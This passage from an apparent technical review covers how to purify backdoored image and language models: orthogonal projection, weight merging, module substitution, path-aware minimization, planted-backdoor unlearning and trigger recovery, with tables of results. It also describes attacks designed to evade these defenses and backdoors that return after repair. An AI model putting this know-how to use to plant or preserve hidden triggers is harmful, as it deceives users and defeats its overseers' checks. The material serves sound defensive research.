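The estimate settles quickly when there is a large gap between $\sigma_k(\mu)$ and $\sigma_{k+1}(\mu)$, the strengths of the $k$th and $(k+1)$th directions. In the experiments, the directions marked for removal after two steps had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with those found using a fully trained clean model.

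With a mismatched proxy, though, $\mu$ is the average gradient on the proxy. More steps bring the reference closer to that average, which can still differ from the average on the victim's own data, so the theorem doesn't explain the last three rows of the table.

This may be partly because the directions depend heavily on the pictures. By the span argument, the reference's directions must lie in the span of the layer's inputs, and the desired answers only affect how strongly each input counts. Two tasks with similar pictures can therefore produce similar directions, while a trigger patch creates inputs that clean pictures rarely produce.

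If this is right, the test with another task was fairly easy, because VQAv2 takes its photographs from COCO and only the questions and answers changed. The shortened captions also used COCO photographs. Flickr30k has different pictures, but they too show everyday scenes. None of the tests used images such as medical scans or satellite images, where the inputs could span quite different directions.

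The wide gap between the two groups of angles also helps. If clean directions lie within 30 degrees of a good reference and backdoor directions lie more than 70 degrees from it, a reference can be off by up to 20 degrees and the threshold will still separate the two groups.

The method can also make larger errors, by removing a legitimate skill or by keeping the backdoor. If the victim model learned to read text in pictures and the proxy never requires it, the reference will lack that skill's direction and the method may remove it. This would explain the lower caption scores. If the proxy contains something similar to the trigger, the reference may include the backdoor's direction, in which case the method will keep it.

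### An attacker who hides the direction

An attacker who knows about OrthoPurify can train the backdoor to stay close to the clean directions. Yang and colleagues built such an attack by adding a penalty to the training loss:

$$L=L_{CE}+\lambda\,\big\lVert\Delta W\,(I-V_{\text{ref}}V_{\text{ref}}^\top)\big\rVert_F^2$$

$L_{CE}$ is the ordinary training loss and $I$ is the identity matrix. The second term penalizes the part of the update outside the reference's directions, with strength $\lambda$. For $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.27, the BadNets backdoor kept an ASR above 91% after repair with the usual 50-degree threshold. Lowering the threshold to 30 degrees left an ASR of up to 25%, and lowering it to 20 degrees reduced the ASR to zero. Stronger penalties destroyed the backdoor during training.

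The researchers suggest using the lowest threshold that preserves quality on clean data. That threshold may be harder to find with a mismatched proxy. Clean directions will probably lie further from the reference, so a threshold of 20 degrees could remove much more of what the model learned for its task. The defender would also need clean examples of the victim's own task to notice the damage. No experiment has combined a mismatched proxy with this attack.

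### Diluting the backdoor with a clean model

A simpler approach averages the victim with a clean model. Chen, Sun and colleagues, in *Lethe*, used it to repair language models (this is a different team from the one behind FRED). The defender fine-tunes the public pretrained model on a small clean dataset, training only small added matrices to save computation, and then merges the result with the victim. If $\theta_0$ are the public weights and $\Delta_{\text{clean}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{victim}}$ are the two updates, a linear merge gives

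$$\theta_{\text{merge}}=\theta_0+t\,\Delta_{\text{clean}}+(1-t)\,\Delta_{\text{victim}}$$

where $t$ sets the share of the clean model. Lethe's default method follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line. For two models fine-tuned from the same weights the angle is usually tiny, so the result is nearly the same.

With $t=0.5$, merging halves everything the victim model learned. The clean model makes up for the lost task knowledge, but not for the lost half of the backdoor. The remaining half may still be strong enough to control the output. In the earlier toy model, halving the trigger weight would leave it at 5, which still outweighs shape and texture together.

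Lethe also adds dictionary definitions of important words to each prompt, to draw the model's attention away from the trigger. This step changes the input, not the weights, so the complete system's results overstate what merging alone achieves. The table separates merging from the added definitions for CBA, an attack whose trigger is spread over several parts of the prompt. The models sort short messages by emotion, and all figures are percentages.

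| Victim | ASR before | ASR, merging alone | ASR, merging and definitions | ACC before → after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 74.9 | 4.7 | 3.6 | 94.6 → 95.0 |
| Llama-2 | 100 | 12.9 | 3.1 | 91.3 → 93.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 93.0 → 93.4 |

Results were weaker for some chat models. With both parts of the defence, DeepSeek-R1 still had an ASR of 16% for a backdoor whose trigger was spread across a conversation. Against another attack, its share of good answers to clean requests fell from 93% to 79%.

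These clean models learned from 10% of the victim's own training data. Chen and colleagues assume that the defender outsourced the fine-tuning and kept the data, which makes the backdoor much easier to remove than it would be for a company that downloaded a finished model. They also tried replacing the real data with 1,600 messages that GPT-5 wrote based on five hand-picked examples. With this synthetic data, ASR for the CBA attack on Llama-2 rose from 3.1% to 6.7%, and accuracy fell from 92.9% to 86.2%.

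The mismatch was mild, since the synthetic messages had the same task and labels as the originals, but it still lowered accuracy by almost 7 points. OrthoPurify uses its reference only to choose which directions to remove, whereas merging puts the clean model's weights, including its mistakes, into the repaired model.

### Replacing modules with those of a related model

In *Cut the Deadwood Out*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2024) tested reference models trained on entirely different datasets. Their method, Guided Module Substitution (GMS), replaces parts of the victim with the corresponding parts of an existing model trained for a similar task, which they call the proxy model.

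A language model consists of a stack of layers, and GMS divides each layer into six modules: four for attention, which relates words to each other, and two for the processing that follows. The search for the best combination works like this:

1. Replace all the selected modules in every layer with those of the proxy model.
2. Try giving the victim back either one whole layer or one type of module across all the selected layers.
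3. Score each option, rewarding a lower ASR and penalising lost accuracy.
4. Keep the best option and repeat until the score stops improving or there is nothing left to give back.
5. Use the combination with the highest score.

The search took four minutes for a model with 24 layers. The defender needs some of the victim's training data to estimate accuracy and ASR for each option, although this data may be poisoned. GMS uses a random sample as its "clean" set and the examples on which the victim is most confident as its "poisoned" set, since backdoored models tend to be very confident about triggered inputs.

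The table shows ACC / ASR in per cent for RoBERTa-large, an improved version of BERT. The SST-2 victim models classify short film reviews by sentiment, and their proxy model was trained on longer IMDB reviews. The AG News victim models sort articles by topic, and their proxy model was trained on BBC articles. BadNets here uses rare strings such as "cf" as triggers, and LWS replaces words with synonyms.

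| Victim's task and attack | Victim | Proxy model alone | Plain averaging | GMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, BadNets | 96.0 / 100 | 89.1 / 7.4 | 94.8 / 84.4 | 91.6 / 4.5 |
| SST-2, LWS | 95.4 / 98.0 | 89.1 / 10.8 | 94.8 / 58.8 | 91.7 / 9.7 |
| AG News, BadNets | 95.1 / 99.9 | 70.2 / 1.5 | 94.1 / 92.7 | 91.0 / 2.5 |
| AG News, LWS | 94.5 / 99.6 | 70.2 / 1.8 | 93.9 / 78.0 | 91.7 / 3.2 |

Plain averaging with one proxy model left most of the backdoor in place, whereas Lethe's merging removed nearly all of it in the emotion tests. The attacks and models differed, but so did the reference models, since Lethe's had learned the victim's exact task and those used for plain averaging had not. A defender whose only reference model learned a different task probably shouldn't rely on averaging.

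The AG News results are better evidence than the SST-2 results that GMS preserves what the victim learned in training. The BBC model alone classified only 70.2% of the AG News articles correctly, while the repaired victims reached about 91%. On SST-2, GMS was only about 2.5 points more accurate than the IMDB model alone, so a defender could have discarded the victim and used the IMDB model with little loss of accuracy.

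Tong and colleagues also repaired SST-2 victim models with proxy models trained on Yelp and Amazon reviews. Accuracy stayed above 92%. ASR was at most 8.1% for the two attacks that insert words or phrases, but reached 23.2% for LWS with the Yelp model. A clean model had an ASR of 12.8% for LWS, so about half of the 23.2% may be ordinary error. All three datasets contain reviews, and the researchers didn't test a proxy model from an unrelated task.

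The repair still worked when 70% of the supposedly clean sample guiding the search contained triggers, with an ASR of about 5% on SST-2 and 1% on AG News. At 80%, the AG News repair failed, with an ASR of 99.75%. The samples always came from the victim's own training set, so the paper doesn't test whether a defender without that set could guide the search with other text.

One result offers a possible way round this. The researchers took the list of modules that GMS had replaced in an SST-2 model with BadNets and replaced the same ones in SST-2 models with other backdoors, without a new search. ASR was 9.8% for an inserted phrase, 22.3% for LWS and 13.2% for HiddenKiller, an attack that rewrites sentences in a particular grammatical form. A defender might therefore plant a known backdoor in their own model, find which modules to replace, and replace the same ones in the suspect model. But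 the reused list came from a model trained for the same task, so nobody knows whether a list from a proxy task would work.

### What the second model must provide

Each of these methods needs a second model whose weight matrices have the same shapes as the victim's. Matching shapes may not be enough, because two networks trained separately can store the same feature in different places. OrthoPurify and Lethe avoid this problem by starting the reference from the weights the victim was fine-tuned from. The company with the traffic-sign classifier could use OrthoPurify only if its supplier had fine-tuned a public model and the company could find out which one. OrthoPurify has also worked outside text generation. On an ImageNet classifier fine-tuned from public weights, it cut the ASR of BadNets from 95.29% to zero without lowering accuracy.

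The second model must also be trustworthy. If the public weights already contain a backdoor, subtracting them removes it from both updates, so OrthoPurify can't detect it and the repaired model will still contain it. Lethe has the same weakness, since $\theta_0$ stays at full strength in the merged model whatever the value of $t$. Comparing a downloaded copy with the publisher's official release would reveal later tampering, but not a backdoor in the release itself.

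Tong and colleagues tested GMS with proxy models that had backdoors of their own:

| Victim's backdoor | Proxy model's backdoor | ACC after repair | ASR for the victim's trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | HiddenKiller | 95.3 | 4.5 |
| HiddenKiller | BadNets | 95.9 | 14.0 |
| BadNets | BadNets, different trigger | 87.8 | 6.8 |
| BadNets | BadNets, same trigger | 95.8 | 100 |

The researchers conclude that GMS works unless the victim and proxy models have identical backdoors. The table supports this only for the victim's backdoor, because the ASR figures measure the response to the victim's trigger. The researchers don't report whether the repaired models responded to the proxy model's trigger. Since GMS copies whole modules from the proxy model, it could remove the victim's backdoor and install the proxy's.

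## Tests of whether the backdoor is really gone

The company with the traffic-sign classifier can't compute the attack success rate (ASR) because it doesn't know the trigger. Testing would reveal the trigger only if the company guessed it, as *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) points out for language models. The company also can't reliably measure clean accuracy without test data for the classifier's original task, so it has to rely on indirect signs.

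### What a defender can measure

The company can run its proxy photographs through the victim and the repaired model and count how often both assign the same class. Low agreement may mean that the repair damaged the classifier. High agreement is harder to interpret, because an unrepaired copy would agree with the victim every time. A damaged model can also score well. In the earlier toy model, a student distilled on images that vary only in shape would match the victim on every proxy image and still have lost the ability to use texture. Disagreement can be a good sign if a foreign photograph happens to activate the backdoor, as some patches seemed to in the work of Hong and colleagues, because a properly repaired model should assign that photograph a different class.

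If the proxy data has correct labels, the company can also measure accuracy on it, but this can miss accuracy the model has lost on its original task. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 model on ImageNet photographs, and it lost accuracy. A test on more ImageNet photographs would probably have missed much of that loss, because the model had just adapted to them.

To check for the backdoor, the defender can search for a small pattern that causes most proxy images to be classified as one class, then try it on the repaired model. Clean classifiers often have such patterns too, so finding one doesn't prove that a backdoor exists. A repaired model that doesn't respond to the pattern may still respond to the real trigger, especially if the repair trained it on that pattern.

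The defender can also plant a second backdoor before the repair and check whether it survives. This gives a true ASR, but only for the defender's own trigger. If the planted backdoor survives, the repair was probably too weak. If it disappears, the defender learns less, because the attacker's backdoor may be more durable.

### Choosing settings without the trigger

The defender also has to decide how strong the repair should be and when to stop, and clean accuracy is a poor guide to these choices. In the D3 experiments on the Blended attack, a defender who chose the setting with the best clean accuracy would have kept the worse repair.

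Some published results depend on choices that a real defender couldn't make. For example, in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tried pruning thresholds from 0.4 to 0.9 for ANP and reported the best result, as judged by both ASR and accuracy. The module-replacement method GMS guides its search with samples from the victim's own training set.

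A defender can copy a rule fixed in advance, such as the 100 passes that Pang and colleagues used for every student. But the same rule can give different results on different proxies. The 100-pass rule left more of the WaNet backdoor in place when the proxy had twice as many CIFAR-10 images, and a defender could not have noticed.

### Backdoors that come back

A low ASR can also mislead researchers who know the trigger. Min and colleagues used a limited amount of clean data to repair CIFAR-10 classifiers with five methods: ANP, I-BAU, FT-SAM, FST and BTI-DBF. BTI-DBF synthesises likely triggers and trains the model to classify images containing them correctly.

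The researchers then trained each repaired model a little further, on a small set of mostly clean images that included a few triggered ones with the attacker's label. They gave the same training to a model that had never had a backdoor. They also gave it to models repaired with the true trigger, by fine-tuning on triggered images with correct labels. The table shows ASR in per cent after the repair and then after the further training:

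| Model | BadNets | Blended | SSBA | Label-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.6 → 0.2 | 0.9 → 8.1 | 0.6 → 1.3 | 0.8 → 1.3 |
| Repaired with the true trigger | 0.9 → 1.1 | 3.4 → 4.9 | 0.5 → 2.5 | 0.5 → 0.4 |
| ANP | 4.2 → 100 | 0.3 → 54.9 | 0.4 → 82.7 | 0.9 → 97.9 |
| I-BAU | 1.6 → 100 | 5.8 → 100 | 1.6 → 94.0 | 2.5 → 99.3 |
| FT-SAM | 2.1 → 100 | 2.0 → 78.9 | 4.8 → 72.2 | 3.1 → 97.9 |
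| FST | 0.8 → 100 | 0.8 → 99.9 | 0.6 → 85.5 | 0.4 → 90.4 |
| BTI-DBF | 1.1 → 100 | 0.0 → 99.8 | 2.5 → 68.6 | 2.6 → 100 |

All 20 ordinary repairs looked successful, but the backdoor came back in every one after further training. A model that had never been backdoored learned little from the same training, so the repaired models must have kept something of the original backdoor. BTI-DBF did no better than the other methods, which suggests its synthesised triggers captured only part of what the real triggers activate.

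An attacker who can retrain a company's model could plant a new backdoor anyway, so the result is more useful as a measurement than as a description of a likely attack. The result still matters to a company that keeps fine-tuning its repaired model on newly collected data, because a few poisoned images could undo the repair.

The researchers could also reactivate backdoors without changing the repaired model by making further small changes to triggered images. This raised ASR by 66 points on average and had little effect on clean models. To prepare the changes, the researchers needed a repaired model that they had retrained. Changes prepared for one repair method still gave an average ASR of 32% on models repaired by other methods.

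### Moving further from the victim

To see why repair with the true trigger worked better, Min and colleagues blended each repaired model's weights with the victim model's in different proportions. With ordinary repairs, ASR rose above 20% once the victim's share passed about half. With the true-trigger repair, ASR was still 2% or less at that point, and the backdoor stayed largely inactive until the victim's share passed 80%. Ordinary repairs had apparently left the weights too close to the victim's, much as plain fine-tuning did in the D3 experiments.

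Their remedy, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), trains on clean images $D_t$ and on images with synthesised triggers and correct labels $D_r$:

$$\min_{W}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r\cup D_t}\Big[L\Big(f\Big(W+\rho\,\frac{W_0-W}{\lVert W_0-W\rVert};\,x\Big),\,y\Big)\Big]$$

$W_0$ are the victim's weights and $W$ are the weights under repair. For each update, PAM takes a step of length $\rho$ from $W$ back towards $W_0$, computes the gradient there, and applies it to $W$.

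Suppose the backdoor depends only on the trigger weight, which is 10 in the victim model, and works whenever that weight is above 3. An ordinary repair might stop at 2.9, where the backdoor fails but a small increase in the weight would restore it. With $\rho=2$, the backdoor must also fail when the weight is moved 2 back toward its value in the victim, so the repair has to bring the weight below 1.

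On the same CIFAR-10 models, PAM left an average ASR of 2.24%, which rose to only 4.55% after the further training. PAM lowered average accuracy from 94.57% to 92.68%. It was less robust on Tiny ImageNet, where ASR after further training averaged 7.48% and reached 14.26% for SSBA.

These results also depend on settings chosen to suit the attack. For CIFAR-10, the researchers set $\rho$ to 0.5 for Blended and SSBA and to 0.9 for BadNets and the label-consistent attack, but a defender doesn't know which attack they face. The paper suggests choosing $\rho$ so that clean accuracy stays above a level such as 92%, and reports that results change little once $\rho$ is above 0.3. Measuring clean accuracy requires labelled test images from the victim's task.

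PAM's training formula requires only images correctly labelled with the victim's classes, so a defender could use a labelled proxy instead of in-distribution data. But the clean data in these tests came from the same benchmarks as the victims' training data. A proxy from another source would probably reduce accuracy more, as it did with other fine-tuning methods.

### Removing one backdoor to remove others

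Knowing the true trigger makes repair easier, but defenders know only the triggers they planted themselves. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a language model to ignore one trigger also disables others. They used six models with 1 to 8 billion weights from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gaperon families.

Each model had up to eight backdoors, each triggered by a sequence of three rare words. One pair of backdoors switched the output to French or German, and another made it positive or negative. A third pair changed the text to capitals or lower case. The last pair made the model write "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".

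The removal data came from FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages. The researchers inserted one known trigger into 1% of the texts, kept the normal continuation, and trained the model for 20 steps. A control run on the same kind of text without triggers left the backdoors intact.

In the Llama model with 8 billion weights, removing the German backdoor or either letter-case backdoor also suppressed the French one. Removing the "Bob" backdoor left the French one almost unchanged. The fixed-sentence backdoors were the hardest to remove indirectly. Their ASR stayed near 100% on average unless the training targeted one of them.

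The Gaperon models come closest to a defender's situation because their French and German backdoors dated from the original pretraining. The researchers later added a lower-case backdoor, and removing it also reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of the French and German ones. Planting and then removing a new backdoor can therefore sometimes help remove an older one.

To explain the pattern, the researchers measured how much each removal changed the model's internal activations. For an untargeted backdoor $b$, they compared the changes from removing another backdoor $b'$ with those from removing $b$ directly:

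$$\mathrm{CASD}_{b',b}=\sum_{\ell}\big|\bar d^{(\ell)}_{b'}-\bar d^{(\ell)}_{b}\big|$$

Here $\bar d^{(\ell)}$ is the average change in component $\ell$ on texts containing $b$'s trigger. When this distance was small, the untargeted backdoor usually stopped working. The rank correlation between the distance and the remaining ASR was about 0.9 for the Llama and Qwen models and 0.7 for the Gaperon ones. A defender can't use the distance as a test, though, because computing it requires the trigger, which the defender doesn't know, and a successful removal of its backdoor.

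The similar triggers may explain some of the carry-over, since the models could have learned to ignore any odd sequence of three words. In one check, the researchers changed the trigger of the positive-tone backdoor to ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the positive-tone backdoor, but removing the positive-tone backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. This pair had not shown strong carry-over before the change, so the check doesn't settle whether similar triggers explain the stronger cases.

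The larger Qwen model's MMLU score fell from 74.7 to 70.0 during the stage that planted the backdoors. The researchers attribute such losses to the continued training on web text rather than to the backdoors. Removing the backdoors caused little further change.

### Overwriting the attacker's answer

Locphylax, from Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Collapse*, plants two backdoors in the suspect model and then removes them. It works as follows:

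1. Train the model to answer "What can I say" whenever either of two chosen triggers is present.
2. At the same time, pull the model's final-layer representations of the two triggers together.
3. Train the model to give the correct answer when either trigger is present.

Step 2 uses the loss

$$L_{\text{cluster}}=\sum_{k\in\{1,2\}}\frac{1}{|I_k|}\sum_{i\in I_k}\Big(\lVert h_i-\mu_k\rVert^2+\lVert h_i-\mu_{k'}\rVert^2\Big)$$

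where $I_k$ is the set of inputs with trigger $k$ and $h_i$ is the final-layer representation of input $i$. The averages for that trigger and the other one are $\mu_k$ and $\mu_{k'}$.

The method relies on the attacker's trigger moving into the same region. In one example, the trigger made a sentiment classifier answer "Aha, negative". After step 1, the same input produced "What can I say", although the defender had never used that trigger. After step 3, the model answered "Negative".

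The main tests used film reviews and three attacker's triggers: a word, a phrase and a long passage. The table gives averages over the three, in per cent:

| Victim | ASR before | ASR, ordinary fine-tuning | ASR, Locphylax | ACC before → after Locphylax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95.6 | 41.5 | 5.9 | 93.5 → 94.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 94.3 | 90.3 | 2.9 | 95.1 → 95.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.3 | 89.6 | 4.4 | 94.3 → 94.4 |

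Lin and colleagues say the method needs no knowledge of the trigger, but they assume the defender has a clean subset of the training data. They didn't test a proxy from another domain or task.

The method worked less well when the attacker's trigger was a grammatical pattern, leaving an ASR of 23.07%. Both planted triggers were inserted strings, so this may be another case where removal carries over best between triggers of the same type. The researchers also report an ASR of zero for a backdoor that makes the model refuse first and then give the harmful answer. That test apparently used only 26 examples, so a true ASR of 10% could still have produced no successes.

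A planted trigger is therefore more reliable for detecting a failed repair than for confirming a successful one. In the Llama experiments of Bouger and colleagues, a defender who had planted and removed the French backdoor would have measured a low attack success rate for it while the "Alice" backdoor still worked.

### Looking for the trigger in a language model

A defender who could recover the trigger could measure ASR directly and use the true trigger in the repair. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of about 800 backdoored language models, with 1 to 70 billion weights, to measure how often a defender can recover it. The defender has the model's weights but no training data or trusted reference model. The defender also knows which behaviour to look for, such as complying with harmful requests or labelling harmful text as safe.

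In the most successful method, the researchers added the real trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens (words or pieces of words). They inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

This measures how well a defender can recognise a trigger that is already on the list, in the position where the attacker used it. Finding a trigger without a list is much harder, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 billion two-token phrases, and testing each on 150 prompts would take 1.5 trillion runs.

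Methods that use gradients to construct a trigger don't need to list every phrase, but they never recovered the real trigger. Instead, they found general jailbreaks, which make the model misbehave without using the backdoor. Random tokens often caused misbehavior too. On one backdoored Qwen model, 97% of them made it label harmful text as safe, so the real trigger's top ranking was uninformative. For another backdoor in the same model, the real trigger ranked 345th.

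Hughes and colleagues tried to separate triggers from jailbreaks by looking inside the model. Let $B$ measure how strongly the model's internal signal for refusing a request is active. For each candidate $c$, they computed

$$r(c)=\frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x_\varnothing)},\qquad \sigma_1=\left\lVert\frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x}\right\rVert$$

where $x_c$ is the prompt with the candidate and $x_\varnothing$ is the prompt without it. The quantity $\sigma_1$ measures how strongly the input affects the refusal signal's dependence on the weights $\theta$. A low ratio suggests that the candidate bypasses the usual refusal mechanism.

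Most real triggers had a ratio below 0.80 and a high attack success rate, while most jailbreaks had higher ratios. The researchers give a threshold of 0.70 in describing the method but use 0.80 for this result, so the threshold may partly reflect the known triggers' ratios. In an earlier blog post on the project, Hughes, Xing and colleagues reported that combining this measure with the refusal signal recovered the trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for the gradient searches.

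Other signs of a backdoor were easier to see. Some backdoored models scored up to 10 points higher or lower on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, than clean models fine-tuned on the same data, but a real defender has no such clean model to compare against. A model is suspicious in itself if almost any odd token can jailbreak it, but this weakness doesn't reveal the trigger or show that a repair removed the backdoor.

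The blog post argues that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing the attacker's aim. Ordinary models already contain countless backdoor-like responses, such as switching to Spanish when told to, so a search without a target would produce a vast number of false alarms. This argument is strong for detection but weaker for purification, since several methods have removed backdoors without that knowledge. However, a defender who doesn't know the aim will find it very hard to confirm that the repair worked.

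### Attackers who plan for the repair

None of these tests includes an attacker who anticipates which proxy dataset the defender will use. Defenders tend to use the same few public datasets, so an attacker could guess which ones are likely and train the victim model to behave on them in ways that protect the backdoor. Bouger and colleagues describe a related risk to their own approach, which is that an attacker could design a backdoor whose removal requires internal changes unlike those that common removals cause.

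The triggers in these tests are also simpler than some that an attacker might use. ToxScreen includes backdoors triggered by a topic or a writing style, but its token search looks only for short strings. The benchmark doesn't cover triggers that depend on the model's awareness of its situation, which Hughes and colleagues consider the most dangerous kind.

The retraining tests also don't show whether a backdoor returns as easily after repair with a mismatched proxy, because Min and colleagues used matching data throughout. Mismatched data tends to move the weights further, which could make the backdoor harder to revive, but the extra movement might be in weights the backdoor doesn't use. Researchers could find out by repairing some copies of a backdoored model with matching data and others with mismatched data, then giving every copy the same further training.
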